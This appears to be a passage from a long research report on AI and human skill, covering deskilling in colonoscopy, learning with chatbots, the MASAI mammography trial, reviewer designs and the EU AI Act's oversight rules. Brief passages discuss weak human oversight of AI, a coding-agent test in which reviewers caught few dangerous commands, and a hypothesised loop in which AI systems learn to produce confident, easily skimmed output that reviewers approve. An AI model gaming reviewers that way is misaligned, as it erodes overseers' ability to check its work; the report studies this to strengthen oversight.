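A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one in its timing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it. Over three years, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25 per cent improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, presents this as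 reassuring but notes that the study covers one hospital and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. The editorial also wrongly says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced. Doctors may also improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could mask a loss of skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning a result that rests on a single study or on a design open to confounding. That seems right. Patients could gain overall even if unaided detection suffers. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* reports a comparison of facilities with and without the software, which found that having it available raised the odds of detecting an adenoma by 22 per cent.

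### Lost skill or lost attention

A change in attention is a more plausible explanation than the Polish doctors forgetting what an adenoma looks like. They had nearly three decades of experience and only three months of part-time help from AI, and they still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without it after its introduction. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Attention can recover quickly, which would fit the Norwegian result.

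Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983), which Margondai and colleagues use to frame the problem, is about a slower loss of skill. Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and takes away the practice those tasks require. It also makes them monitor the machine, which people do badly for long periods. In colonoscopy, the doctor's own eye matters most when the software misses a growth. The missed growths are likely to include the difficult cases, and a doctor who has come to wait for the software's marks will be least prepared for them.

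Evidence from aviation partly supports this argument. In a 2014 study of pilots in automated cockpits, Casner and colleagues found that manual flying skills had stayed largely intact, but that pilots had declined in cognitive skills such as keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. However, in their reply to critics, the Polish researchers cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual skills. Endoscopists need both kinds of skill, to manoeuvre the camera and to recognise what it shows, and the aviation evidence doesn't establish which would fade first.

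### Learning with AI

The doctors in Poland had learned their skill before the software arrived. For beginners, the evidence of harm is stronger because it includes randomised experiments. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave high-school pupils in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did much better in practice than pupils without AI, but scored 17 per cent worse on a later exam that both groups took unaided. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

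Anthropic's trial with programmers had a similar result. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI impacts skill formation*, 2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked by hand. The gap was largest for questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need to verify AI-written code. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it do the work. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

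The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles. Participants could request simulated AI help during the middle phase, then had to work without it. Those who requested help did worse afterwards, though they may have been the ones who found the puzzles hardest. Participants also requested help more often when it was cheap.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for a pattern in their practice records that may indicate they were using AI as a substitute for practice. A stronger pattern went with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. The paper attributes this difference to the contests admitting people who use AI to support their practice and excluding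 those who use it to avoid practising. Two programmers can submit equally good work with AI but differ greatly in what they could do alone, so an employer who sees only the assisted work can't tell them apart.

The best evidence against a general loss of skill comes from older tools. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' calculation and problem-solving skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, and a chatbot can do that part as well. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might be more harmful for this reason, but they do not treat this as established. The Turkish trial supports the narrower conclusion that the harm depends on how much of the thinking the tool leaves to the learner.

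### Can people define good work they no longer do?

Margondai and colleagues distinguish between the abilities to verify and to specify, which suggests that people might keep the job of specification even if verification fades without practice. Colonoscopy offers one good example for this view and one against it.

In favour of their view, people don't need to be able to perform a procedure to know what they want from it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, reports that detection software increases the removal of harmless polyps by about 11 to 39 per cent. Someone has to decide how many needless removals are acceptable for each additional adenoma found, and patients have at least as good a claim to make that decision as endoscopists do.

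The adenoma detection rate challenges the view that only practitioners can say what good work is. Researchers showed that the rate matters by linking it to patients' later cancers, which a statistician could do without having performed a colonoscopy. About a quarter of endoscopists in a large trial did not reach the recommended rate. Many of them presumably thought their work was good enough and had not learned otherwise from daily practice.

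The counterargument is that a criterion is only a proxy for what people want, and people need to be familiar with the work to notice when it stops being a good one. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, gives an example. Adenoma detection held up or improved with AI, but in the rooms without AI, doctors found significantly more adenomas of 6 millimetres or larger and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. It also argues that a high detection rate used to be a sign of careful inspection, but could stop being one if software adds tiny adenomas to the count.

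The letter may be wrong about the cause, because the hospital didn't assign patients to rooms at random. Despite the statistical matching, more of the seriously ill could have ended up in the rooms without AI. The letter's reasoning still shows what a manager who hasn't examined a bowel for ten years might miss. She would see the detection rate rise and conclude that quality had improved. She could learn from cancer records that she was wrong, but only years later.

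So the claim that preferences don't fade seems right about aims, such as preventing cancer without too many needless removals, but less convincing about criteria, which make up most of a specification. In earlier studies, people grading AI outputs found some of their criteria only by reading the outputs. Someone who no longer does or observes the work can't correct their criteria this way. Patients and the public could help a hospital set the aims, while practising endoscopists check whether the criteria still serve them.

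### The Missing Junior Loop

Experts can keep their skills up only if there are experts in the first place. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of the routine work that trains juniors the *Missing Junior Loop*. In their model, the stock of human experience *S* changes at the rate

*δ* × *E*^*γ* × (*P* + *σQ*)^(1 − *γ*) − *d* × *S*

where *E* is time spent in education, *P* is time spent doing real work, *Q* is time in simulated practice and *σ* is how realistic the simulation is, from 0 to 1. The exponent *γ* sets the importance of theory relative to practice, *δ* is the speed of learning, and *d* is the rate at which experience is lost. Because the formula multiplies education by practice, no amount of education can make up for having no practice at all.

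Suppose *γ* is 0.3, so that practice counts for more than theory, and automation removes three quarters of juniors' routine work. New experience accumulates at 0.25^0.7, or 38 per cent, of the old rate, and the stock of experience eventually shrinks by the same proportion. If juniors spend the freed time in simulations that are half as useful as real work, the stock settles at 72 per cent of its former size. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured *γ* or *σ* for endoscopists or programmers.

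There is some evidence for the first step. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues showing a decline in demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. Margondai and colleagues note that other researchers attribute the decline in junior software jobs to higher interest rates, excessive hiring after 2021 and tax changes. Even if AI is responsible, it will take years to learn whether fewer junior jobs now lead to fewer experts later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that current data record how people use their existing skills much better than whether new people are acquiring any. It doesn't claim that current evidence proves large-scale erosion.

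Trainees with detection software still perform the whole procedure, so colonoscopy isn't yet a clear case of the loop. Freelance work may be closer. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients now use AI for routine writing and code, and pay freelancers less to correct the result than they used to pay for original work. Writers then spend time removing AI errors instead of doing the work that once built their skill. Translators went through this earlier, when agencies began paying them a reduced rate to correct machine translations.

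Rajpal's paper is a workshop position paper, and its account of freelancers rests partly on interviews not yet published. Rajpal says that catching mistakes in fluent output can require more skill than doing the work from scratch, but expects people who do it for years to build no expertise worth having. Both could be true if clients pay too little for careful checking, so that freelancers learn to do it quickly and badly. Better pay and feedback on missed errors might then turn the same task into useful training, and Rajpal asks whether validation work could be designed to provide it.

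### Unaided practice

The most common proposal for preserving skills is to switch the AI off at regular intervals. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice without it, either in routine work or in simulation, and want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter about the Polish study, propose regular sessions without AI for trainees. Margondai and colleagues draw on airline pilots' recurrent manual training and advise people to schedule unaided practice in any skill they want to keep.

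None of them reports a test of the idea, and the Polish study gives reason to doubt it. Its doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software, and if the decline was real, this much unaided practice did not prevent it. They apparently lacked feedback. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma on a day without AI usually doesn't find out, and so has no reason to look harder. Practice on recorded procedures with known adenomas would show doctors what they had overlooked. It would also measure their skill without changes in the mix of patients affecting the result.

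The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy is more cautious. In *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, Mori, Kopylov and colleagues set out its position that clinics should monitor detection rates before, during and after introducing AI. They say a clinic might need a period without the software to see its effect on doctors, and could consider withdrawing it if the results are bad. This advice rests on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies to grade. The society makes no recommendation on whether trainees should start with AI or first learn to work without it.

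For learners, there is better evidence for changing the tool than for limiting its use, since the Turkish pupils whose chatbot gave hints avoided most of the harm. An endoscopy version might let trainees inspect a section of bowel before it shows them the software's marks. They would get both practice and immediate feedback, but the patient's examination would take longer.

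## Breast screening and other trials of how to divide the work

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in Sweden, radiologists read each mammogram before turning on the software's marks. The software's more important role was to give each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. Screening this way found more cancers with far fewer readings. In many other experiments, people working with a strong AI system did worse than the system alone.

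### How the score divided the work

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. The MASAI trial tested an alternative on 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. It randomly assigned half to reading by two radiologists without AI, and half to reading with Transpara, a program trained to find signs of cancer in mammograms.

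*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which the program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms expected at each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but turned on the marks only after reading the image without them. The riskiest 1 per cent of mammograms carried a special flag, and the researchers told radiologists to recall the women concerned for more tests unless the flag was obviously a false alarm. When the program failed to produce a score, the mammogram got a standard reading.

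The researchers chose the cut-offs, and the radiologists made every decision about recall and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The researchers also decided how much harm to tolerate. They could stop the trial if detection with AI fell to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the roughly 5 they expected without it. They would accept up to 20 per cent more *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after screening has failed to find them. They set that margin by weighing interval cancers against the reading workload, which is judgement in the economists' sense.

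Lång and colleagues give the results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group, apart from 306 who had no score:

| Score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | one | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | one | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | two | 208 | 72.3 |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the effect of other cut-offs. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist reading the lowest group finds one cancer in about 100 hours. An older meta-analysis they cite found that a second reader adds 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, if a second radiologist had also read the mammograms scored 8 and 9, the 6,351 extra readings would have taken 127 hours and found about three more cancers, or one every 45 hours.

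Radiologists would therefore find about twice as many cancers in an hour of second readings for the middle group as in an hour spent on the lowest group. But if they switched to the middle group, nobody would look at the mammograms of three women in four. Some women might object to that even if it saved lives overall, so the choice of cut-off depends on more than efficiency.

A Spanish study tested this more automated approach. According to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026), no radiologist read the mammograms that software classed as low risk. Workload fell by 63.6 per cent and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, which exceeded the study's limit. Allegretto adds in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

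### What MASAI found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the screening results for everyone in the trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
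|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51 per cent), with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the standard rate (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the upper end is just below the researchers' preset limit of 1.20, the trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

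The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (the rates correspond to about 82 with AI and 93 without). Chance may explain part of this difference. If it doesn't, most of the extra cancers would not have come to light before the next screening round. Finding them early could still spare women harsher treatment, but some might never have caused any harm. Reassuringly, the AI group had 58 more invasive tumours of 20 millimetres or less and no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind least likely to progress. The trial has not shown whether fewer women die when AI is used.

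The radiologists often overruled the program. Among the first 39,996 women, it flagged 490 as extra-high risk. Radiologists were instructed to recall all of them but recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have increased total recalls by about a third. In the coding-agent test, by contrast, testers refused only 14 per cent of dangerous commands. The radiologists had several advantages over the testers. Most read thousands of mammograms a year, each could see the whole image, and they could learn from later tests on the women they recalled.

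MASAI shows that radiologists with AI did better than two radiologists without it, but it can't show how much the radiologists improved on the software, because there was no group in which the software decided alone. The trial also used only one AI system, one make of mammography machine and one reading centre with mostly experienced staff. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work published from 2015 to 2025, warns against assuming that such systems perform equally well elsewhere. It measures accuracy by the chance that a system gives a random mammogram with cancer a higher score than a random one without. That chance averages about 89 per cent, but in a new programme it could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 96 per cent.

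### When the person subtracts value

The largest comparison of people, AI and the two together is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments and 370 results. As Margondai and colleagues summarise it, combinations did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (Hedges' *g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If the better of the two averages 80 on a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the combination averages 77.7.

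Combinations still beat people working alone, by 0.64. MASAI made this second comparison, so its success doesn't contradict the meta-analysis.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One explanation is that people who are worse at the task than the AI will often misjudge when to overrule it.

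Results varied widely, and almost 98 per cent of that variation reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average of −0.23 is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Most of the experiments also used simple classifiers that predate today's large language models. Newer systems are much stronger, so people might now reduce performance on more tasks. But newer systems can also explain their outputs and answer questions, and the older experiments provide little evidence on whether that helps.

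Margondai and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues with the language model GPT-4. Doctors who could consult it had a median score of 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 per cent for doctors who couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment shows that access to good advice may not improve people's decisions if they don't know when to take it.

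According to Margondai and colleagues, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading. The second mistake is easy to make. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of having a disease, and a shadow on an X-ray leads both the radiologist and the software to raise that to 80 per cent. Because both are relying on the same shadow, the right estimate is still 80 per cent. A radiologist who treats the two estimates as separate evidence would multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, get 16 to 1, and put the chance at 94 per cent.

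Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80 per cent to between 20 and 45 per cent. The drop was smaller for more experienced radiologists, but they were still affected.

That result shows how vulnerable readers are to a bad suggestion, but not how often one would harm a patient. Suppose accuracy is 80 per cent without AI, 95 per cent when the AI is right and 30 per cent when it is wrong (the last two figures are invented). Radiologists would do better with the AI as long as it was wrong in fewer than 23 per cent of cases. If it was wrong in 5 per cent, their accuracy would be almost 92 per cent, although they would miss most of its mistakes. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when oversight is very weak.

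Agarwal's radiologists trusted the AI too little and Dratsch's trusted it too much, so a general warning to be sceptical could help the second group and harm the first. A better AI system can also make over-reliance worse. In a study of recruiters by Dell'Acqua (2022), those with a higher-quality system read CVs less carefully and performed worse than those whose system was deliberately imperfect.

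Sánchez finds the strongest evidence of benefit in perceptual tasks, such as breast screening and colonoscopy, and treats open-ended clinical reasoning separately. A radiologist can look again at the spot the software marked, while someone reviewing a long argument may have to reconstruct it.

### Finished analyses and analyses built step by step

In an experiment from September 2026, *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues compared ways of giving people AI help with an open-ended task. Participants recruited online each prepared to negotiate for an aid organisation that wanted to deliver food to a refugee camp, where a local militia commander controlled access. They had 15 minutes to study 15 documents, about 7,000 words in all, and then answered questions about both sides' aims and limits and a possible deal.

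The 800 people in the analysis each had one of four versions of the software. The first provided only the documents and space for notes. The second added a chatbot. The third also opened with a finished AI analysis, organised by a framework that professional humanitarian negotiators use. The fourth started with the same framework empty and filled it in as the participant discussed the case with the chatbot, and the participant could accept or reject later changes.

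Two experienced negotiators wrote a rubric, and an AI grader measured how much of it each person's answers covered. The three groups with AI covered 3.65 percentage points more than the group without it. The two groups with the framework covered 2.36 points more than the chatbot group. People who built the analysis step by step scored 3.19 points higher than those who received it complete, but the confidence interval (−0.14 to 6.52) just includes zero.

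Of the people who worked with AI, those who received the finished analysis reported the most mental effort, averaging 6.55 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.17 for those who built theirs gradually. Those given the finished analysis probably reported more effort because they had to read it on top of the original documents. None of the AI versions reduced effort compared with working unaided.

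In effect, the participants given a finished analysis mainly had to verify it, while those given an empty framework specified what they wanted to know as they went along. The second group asked a wider range of questions, such as where the two sides' interests overlapped, and did at least as well with less effort. This supports shifting people's work from approving outputs towards specifying what they want, at least if they can do so a little at a time, which is easier than writing a complete policy in advance.

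Participants rarely checked the chatbot's answers, even when they chose the questions themselves. Only 72 of the 2,992 messages in the three AI groups asked the chatbot to check, defend or correct something. None of the AI versions made people better at identifying the risks of the deal they had proposed. Participants with AI also felt less ownership of the result, including those who had directed the analysis themselves.

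The study has some weaknesses. Fewer than half of the 1,712 people who started were included in the analysis, and completion rates differed between groups, so the people who finished in each group may not be comparable. The participants were not selected for negotiating experience. They also kept their notes, chats and AI analyses on screen while they answered, so part of the gain in coverage may come from having good material to refer to.

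### Designs for better review

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that supervising AI agents wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. It proposes many remedies but tests none. Other studies provide evidence for some of them.

One proposal is for reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's. This should stop them from using the AI's answer as a starting point, and it leaves a record for auditors. Ma and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that designs forcing people to think can reduce over-reliance on AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may not like such systems.

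MASAI is only partial evidence for judging first. Radiologists read the image before seeing the marks, but they already knew the risk score. The researchers wanted the score to influence them, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones. The trial can't show whether hiding the marks helped. Judging first also requires a person to do the whole task every time, which removes most of the savings from automation, so it makes most sense for cases that are worth the extra work.

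Escalating selected cases has the best support, because MASAI tested it on a large scale. About 7 per cent of the mammograms went to two radiologists, and these contained 85 per cent of the cancers found in the early analysis. Escalation gives reviewers fewer cases, each more likely to matter, but it works only as well as the score that selects them. The AI group had 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the standard group. The difference could easily be chance, but if a type of cancer tended to get low scores, usually only one radiologist would read those mammograms.

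Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Margondai and colleagues recommend the same method for checking whether people are approving outputs without reading them. The coding-agent test shows that planted errors can measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which approval rates can't. Many planted errors are needed, though, because small samples give imprecise estimates. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the measured detection rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent.

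If 1,000 cases contain five real errors, planting 20 more makes errors five times as common. Reviewers who notice may become more alert, so the test would overstate their normal performance. That added alertness might be a good reason to keep planting errors permanently. Wu and colleagues argue that reviewers need regular exposure to AI failures to keep their skills current, and planted errors could provide it. The coding test used only one planted command per person, so it can't show whether repetition keeps people alert. Mitchell and colleagues would use missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse to rate employees.

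Another option is to give reviewers independent information, but the evidence on this is mixed. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, the software acted as a third reader whose results the radiologists couldn't see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that images above a set score went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had picked them out. Independence should help most when the software detects different things from people. It apparently does, since in earlier studies the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45 per cent of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer.

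Even so, Hernström and colleagues report that ScreenTrustCAD and a Hungarian study found only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than two radiologists without AI. They suggest that MASAI's larger gain may come from showing radiologists the AI's findings while they read, or from different software. AI may therefore be more useful when it directs radiologists' attention as they read than when it gives a separate opinion.

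A reviewer of written arguments could be given the case against the AI's answer as well as the case for it. Margondai and colleagues cite experiments in which two AI models debated a question in front of a weaker judge. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60 to 88 per cent when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but the gains shrank or disappeared in other settings.

Reviewers might also do better with less to review. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shared shifts, rotation between tasks and automatic checks to handle whatever needs no judgement. Margondai and colleagues cite vigilance research confirming that people get worse over time at watching systems that rarely fail. That makes breaks plausible, but it doesn't show how long a shift should be or whether rotation restores attention. MASAI reduced the total number of readings, but it didn't test whether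 radiologists read better when they had fewer to do in a session.

Volume limits won't help much if employers reward speed. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and to choose reviewers who don't benefit from approval. Cigna instead scored its medical directors on productivity every month.

Tired reviewing may also affect the AI systems themselves, because companies use people's approvals to evaluate and sometimes train them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, systems could learn to produce more of it, which would weaken review further. They have not measured this possible feedback loop.

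### Help with specification

Most of these measures help people ratify or verify. Recording a view first, consulting separate evidence and working shorter sessions all improve decisions about a proposal that already exists. Planted errors can also inform specification. For example, if a hospital learned that its readers missed half of the planted cancers in one group of images, it could send that group to two readers.

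The step-by-step framework in Ma and colleagues' experiment is the clearest example of direct help with specification, because it reminded people of questions they might not have thought to ask. But it also reflected someone else's idea of good preparation. Ma and colleagues recommend letting users inspect and revise such frameworks, though their experiment didn't test this. Wu and colleagues also offer a proposal, which extends the idea of judging first to specification. They want researchers who use AI interviewers to design the survey and do the initial coding of answers themselves, so that an AI draft doesn't determine what they look for.

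A randomised trial can test a specification once it is written. MASAI tested one set of cut-offs, with a limit on acceptable harm and a point at which the researchers could stop the trial. Few people who write refund policies, permission rules or rubrics get to test them this way. Even MASAI compared its cut-offs only with standard reading, not with other cut-offs, so nobody knows whether two readers for scores of 9 and 10 would have been better.

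In November 2026, England launched a trial of another way to divide the work. It will test whether software can replace the second human reader of mammograms (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*) and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, 2026, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*).

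## The EU AI Act: what human oversight the law requires

The MASAI researchers could decide what radiologists would see and when they could overrule the software. The European Union's AI Act will limit such choices for systems it classes as high-risk, including software for education, credit assessment, law enforcement and hiring. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example. The Act divides most duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system. Article 9 lets the provider set most of the standard the system has to meet.

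### What an overseer must be able to do

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
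- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it in a safe state.

The article requires that people be able to do these things, but it doesn't say how many outputs they must look at or for how long. Cigna's medical directors, who signed refusals in batches without opening the files, would have had trouble interpreting the outputs. But a system that let reviewers open any file with one click might comply even if they never opened one.

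The requirement on automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, because people can be aware of a bias and still act on it. A provider might try to satisfy the requirement with only an on-screen warning.

In one case the Act does require people to check every output. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider the check disproportionate. The safeguard also depends on how carefully the two people check. If each were as likely to catch a wrong match as Anthropic's testers were to refuse a dangerous command (13.6 per cent), two working independently would catch about 25 per cent of wrong matches (1 − 0.864²).

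### The deployer's duties

The provider builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 of the Act then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The deployer must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must generally tell people if such a system helps to make decisions about them.

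The words "authority" and "support" matter most to someone in the position of UnitedHealth's care coordinators, who reportedly had a target tied to the software's projections. An employer who disciplined overseers for disagreeing with the system could hardly claim to have given them authority. But the article sets no specific rules on targets or workloads, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

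### Article 9: who decides what is good enough

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the AI system does. The provider must identify and reduce the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It should first remove risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then control the ones it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

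The measures must ensure that the remaining risk, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". That sentence doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the provider does, because it runs the risk management system. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must also test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The Act doesn't specify the metrics or thresholds.

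This is specification, and the law requires it before anyone uses the system. Under Article 14, oversight matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements. The overseer therefore faces the problems that the provider couldn't eliminate through design, much as Bainbridge said automation leaves people with the hardest tasks.

Outsiders rarely check the provider's judgement before a sale. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by an outside body. The provider of a hiring tool does its own assessment. It must show its risk file to the authorities on request but need not publish it, whereas anyone can read how many lung-allocation points a transplant candidate gets for her blood type.

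### A hiring tool under both articles

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs, and a supermarket chain wants to use it to choose whom to interview for warehouse jobs. (The figures are invented.)

Under Article 9, the software company identifies the risk that the tool will recommend qualified women less often than qualified men. It chooses a metric, the women's recommendation rate divided by the men's, and tests the tool on CVs from 1,000 men and 1,000 women whom experts consider qualified. The tool recommends 300 of the men and 255 of the women, a ratio of 0.85. Whether it passes depends on the threshold the company chose beforehand:

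| Threshold | Result |
|---|---|
| Ratio of at least 0.80 in the test | passes |
| Ratio of at least 0.90 in the test | fails |
| 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 0.80 | fails (0.74 to 0.98) |

To pass the strictest version with the same ratio, the company would have needed about 5,500 CVs from each sex. Any of the three versions could be described as a metric and threshold defined in advance. Article 9 does not specify whether 0.80 or 0.90 is right, though discrimination law still applies to the results, so a provider that accepted a ratio of 0.5 would run a serious legal risk.

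Under Article 14, the company gives recruiters a screen that shows which facts raised or lowered each score, a way to move an applicant up or down, and a button to turn the ranking off. Under Article 26, the chain assigns oversight to Marta, an experienced recruiter, trains her, and tells her she may overrule the tool.

A thousand people apply, of whom 200 men and 200 women are qualified. If the tool performs as it did in the test and recommends nobody unqualified, Marta gets a shortlist of 60 men and 51 women. She reads all 111 CVs carefully and finds nothing wrong, because everyone on the list is qualified. Equal treatment would have added nine more women, who are among the other 889 applicants. Reading those CVs at three minutes each would take her about 44 hours. She would find 149 qualified women and 140 qualified men, but she couldn't tell which nine women would have been on a fair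 list.

Marta has every power that Article 14 describes and still can't correct this fault. The chain could find it by comparing recommendation rates over many rounds of hiring. For characteristics such as ethnicity, that may mean processing sensitive data. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extends a legal basis for such processing to deployers when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

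The chain can choose among tools, decide how many people to interview and monitor the results. It can ask for a stricter threshold before it buys a tool, but if it substantially modifies the tool itself, it takes on the provider's duties. Marta decides individual cases. An applicant has no say over the 0.80 threshold, but she learns that the chain used AI. Under Article 86, if a decision based on the tool seriously harms her, she can ask the chain for the main elements of the decision and the role the tool played.

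Some deployers must also assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. These are mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services or assess credit or certain insurance risks. A supermarket chain hiring its own staff would not normally have to do this assessment. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for deployers that do.

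### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applies to the chain yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and the other uses in Annex III. For AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review.

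Some systems will be exempt for longer. If the provider lawfully sold at least one copy of a particular type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers private deployers, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives a provider a reason to release its hiring tool before December 2027 and then leave the design alone, though that is hard with software that needs regular improvement.

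According to the Omnibus, the delay is partly due to missing technical standards. These matter because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

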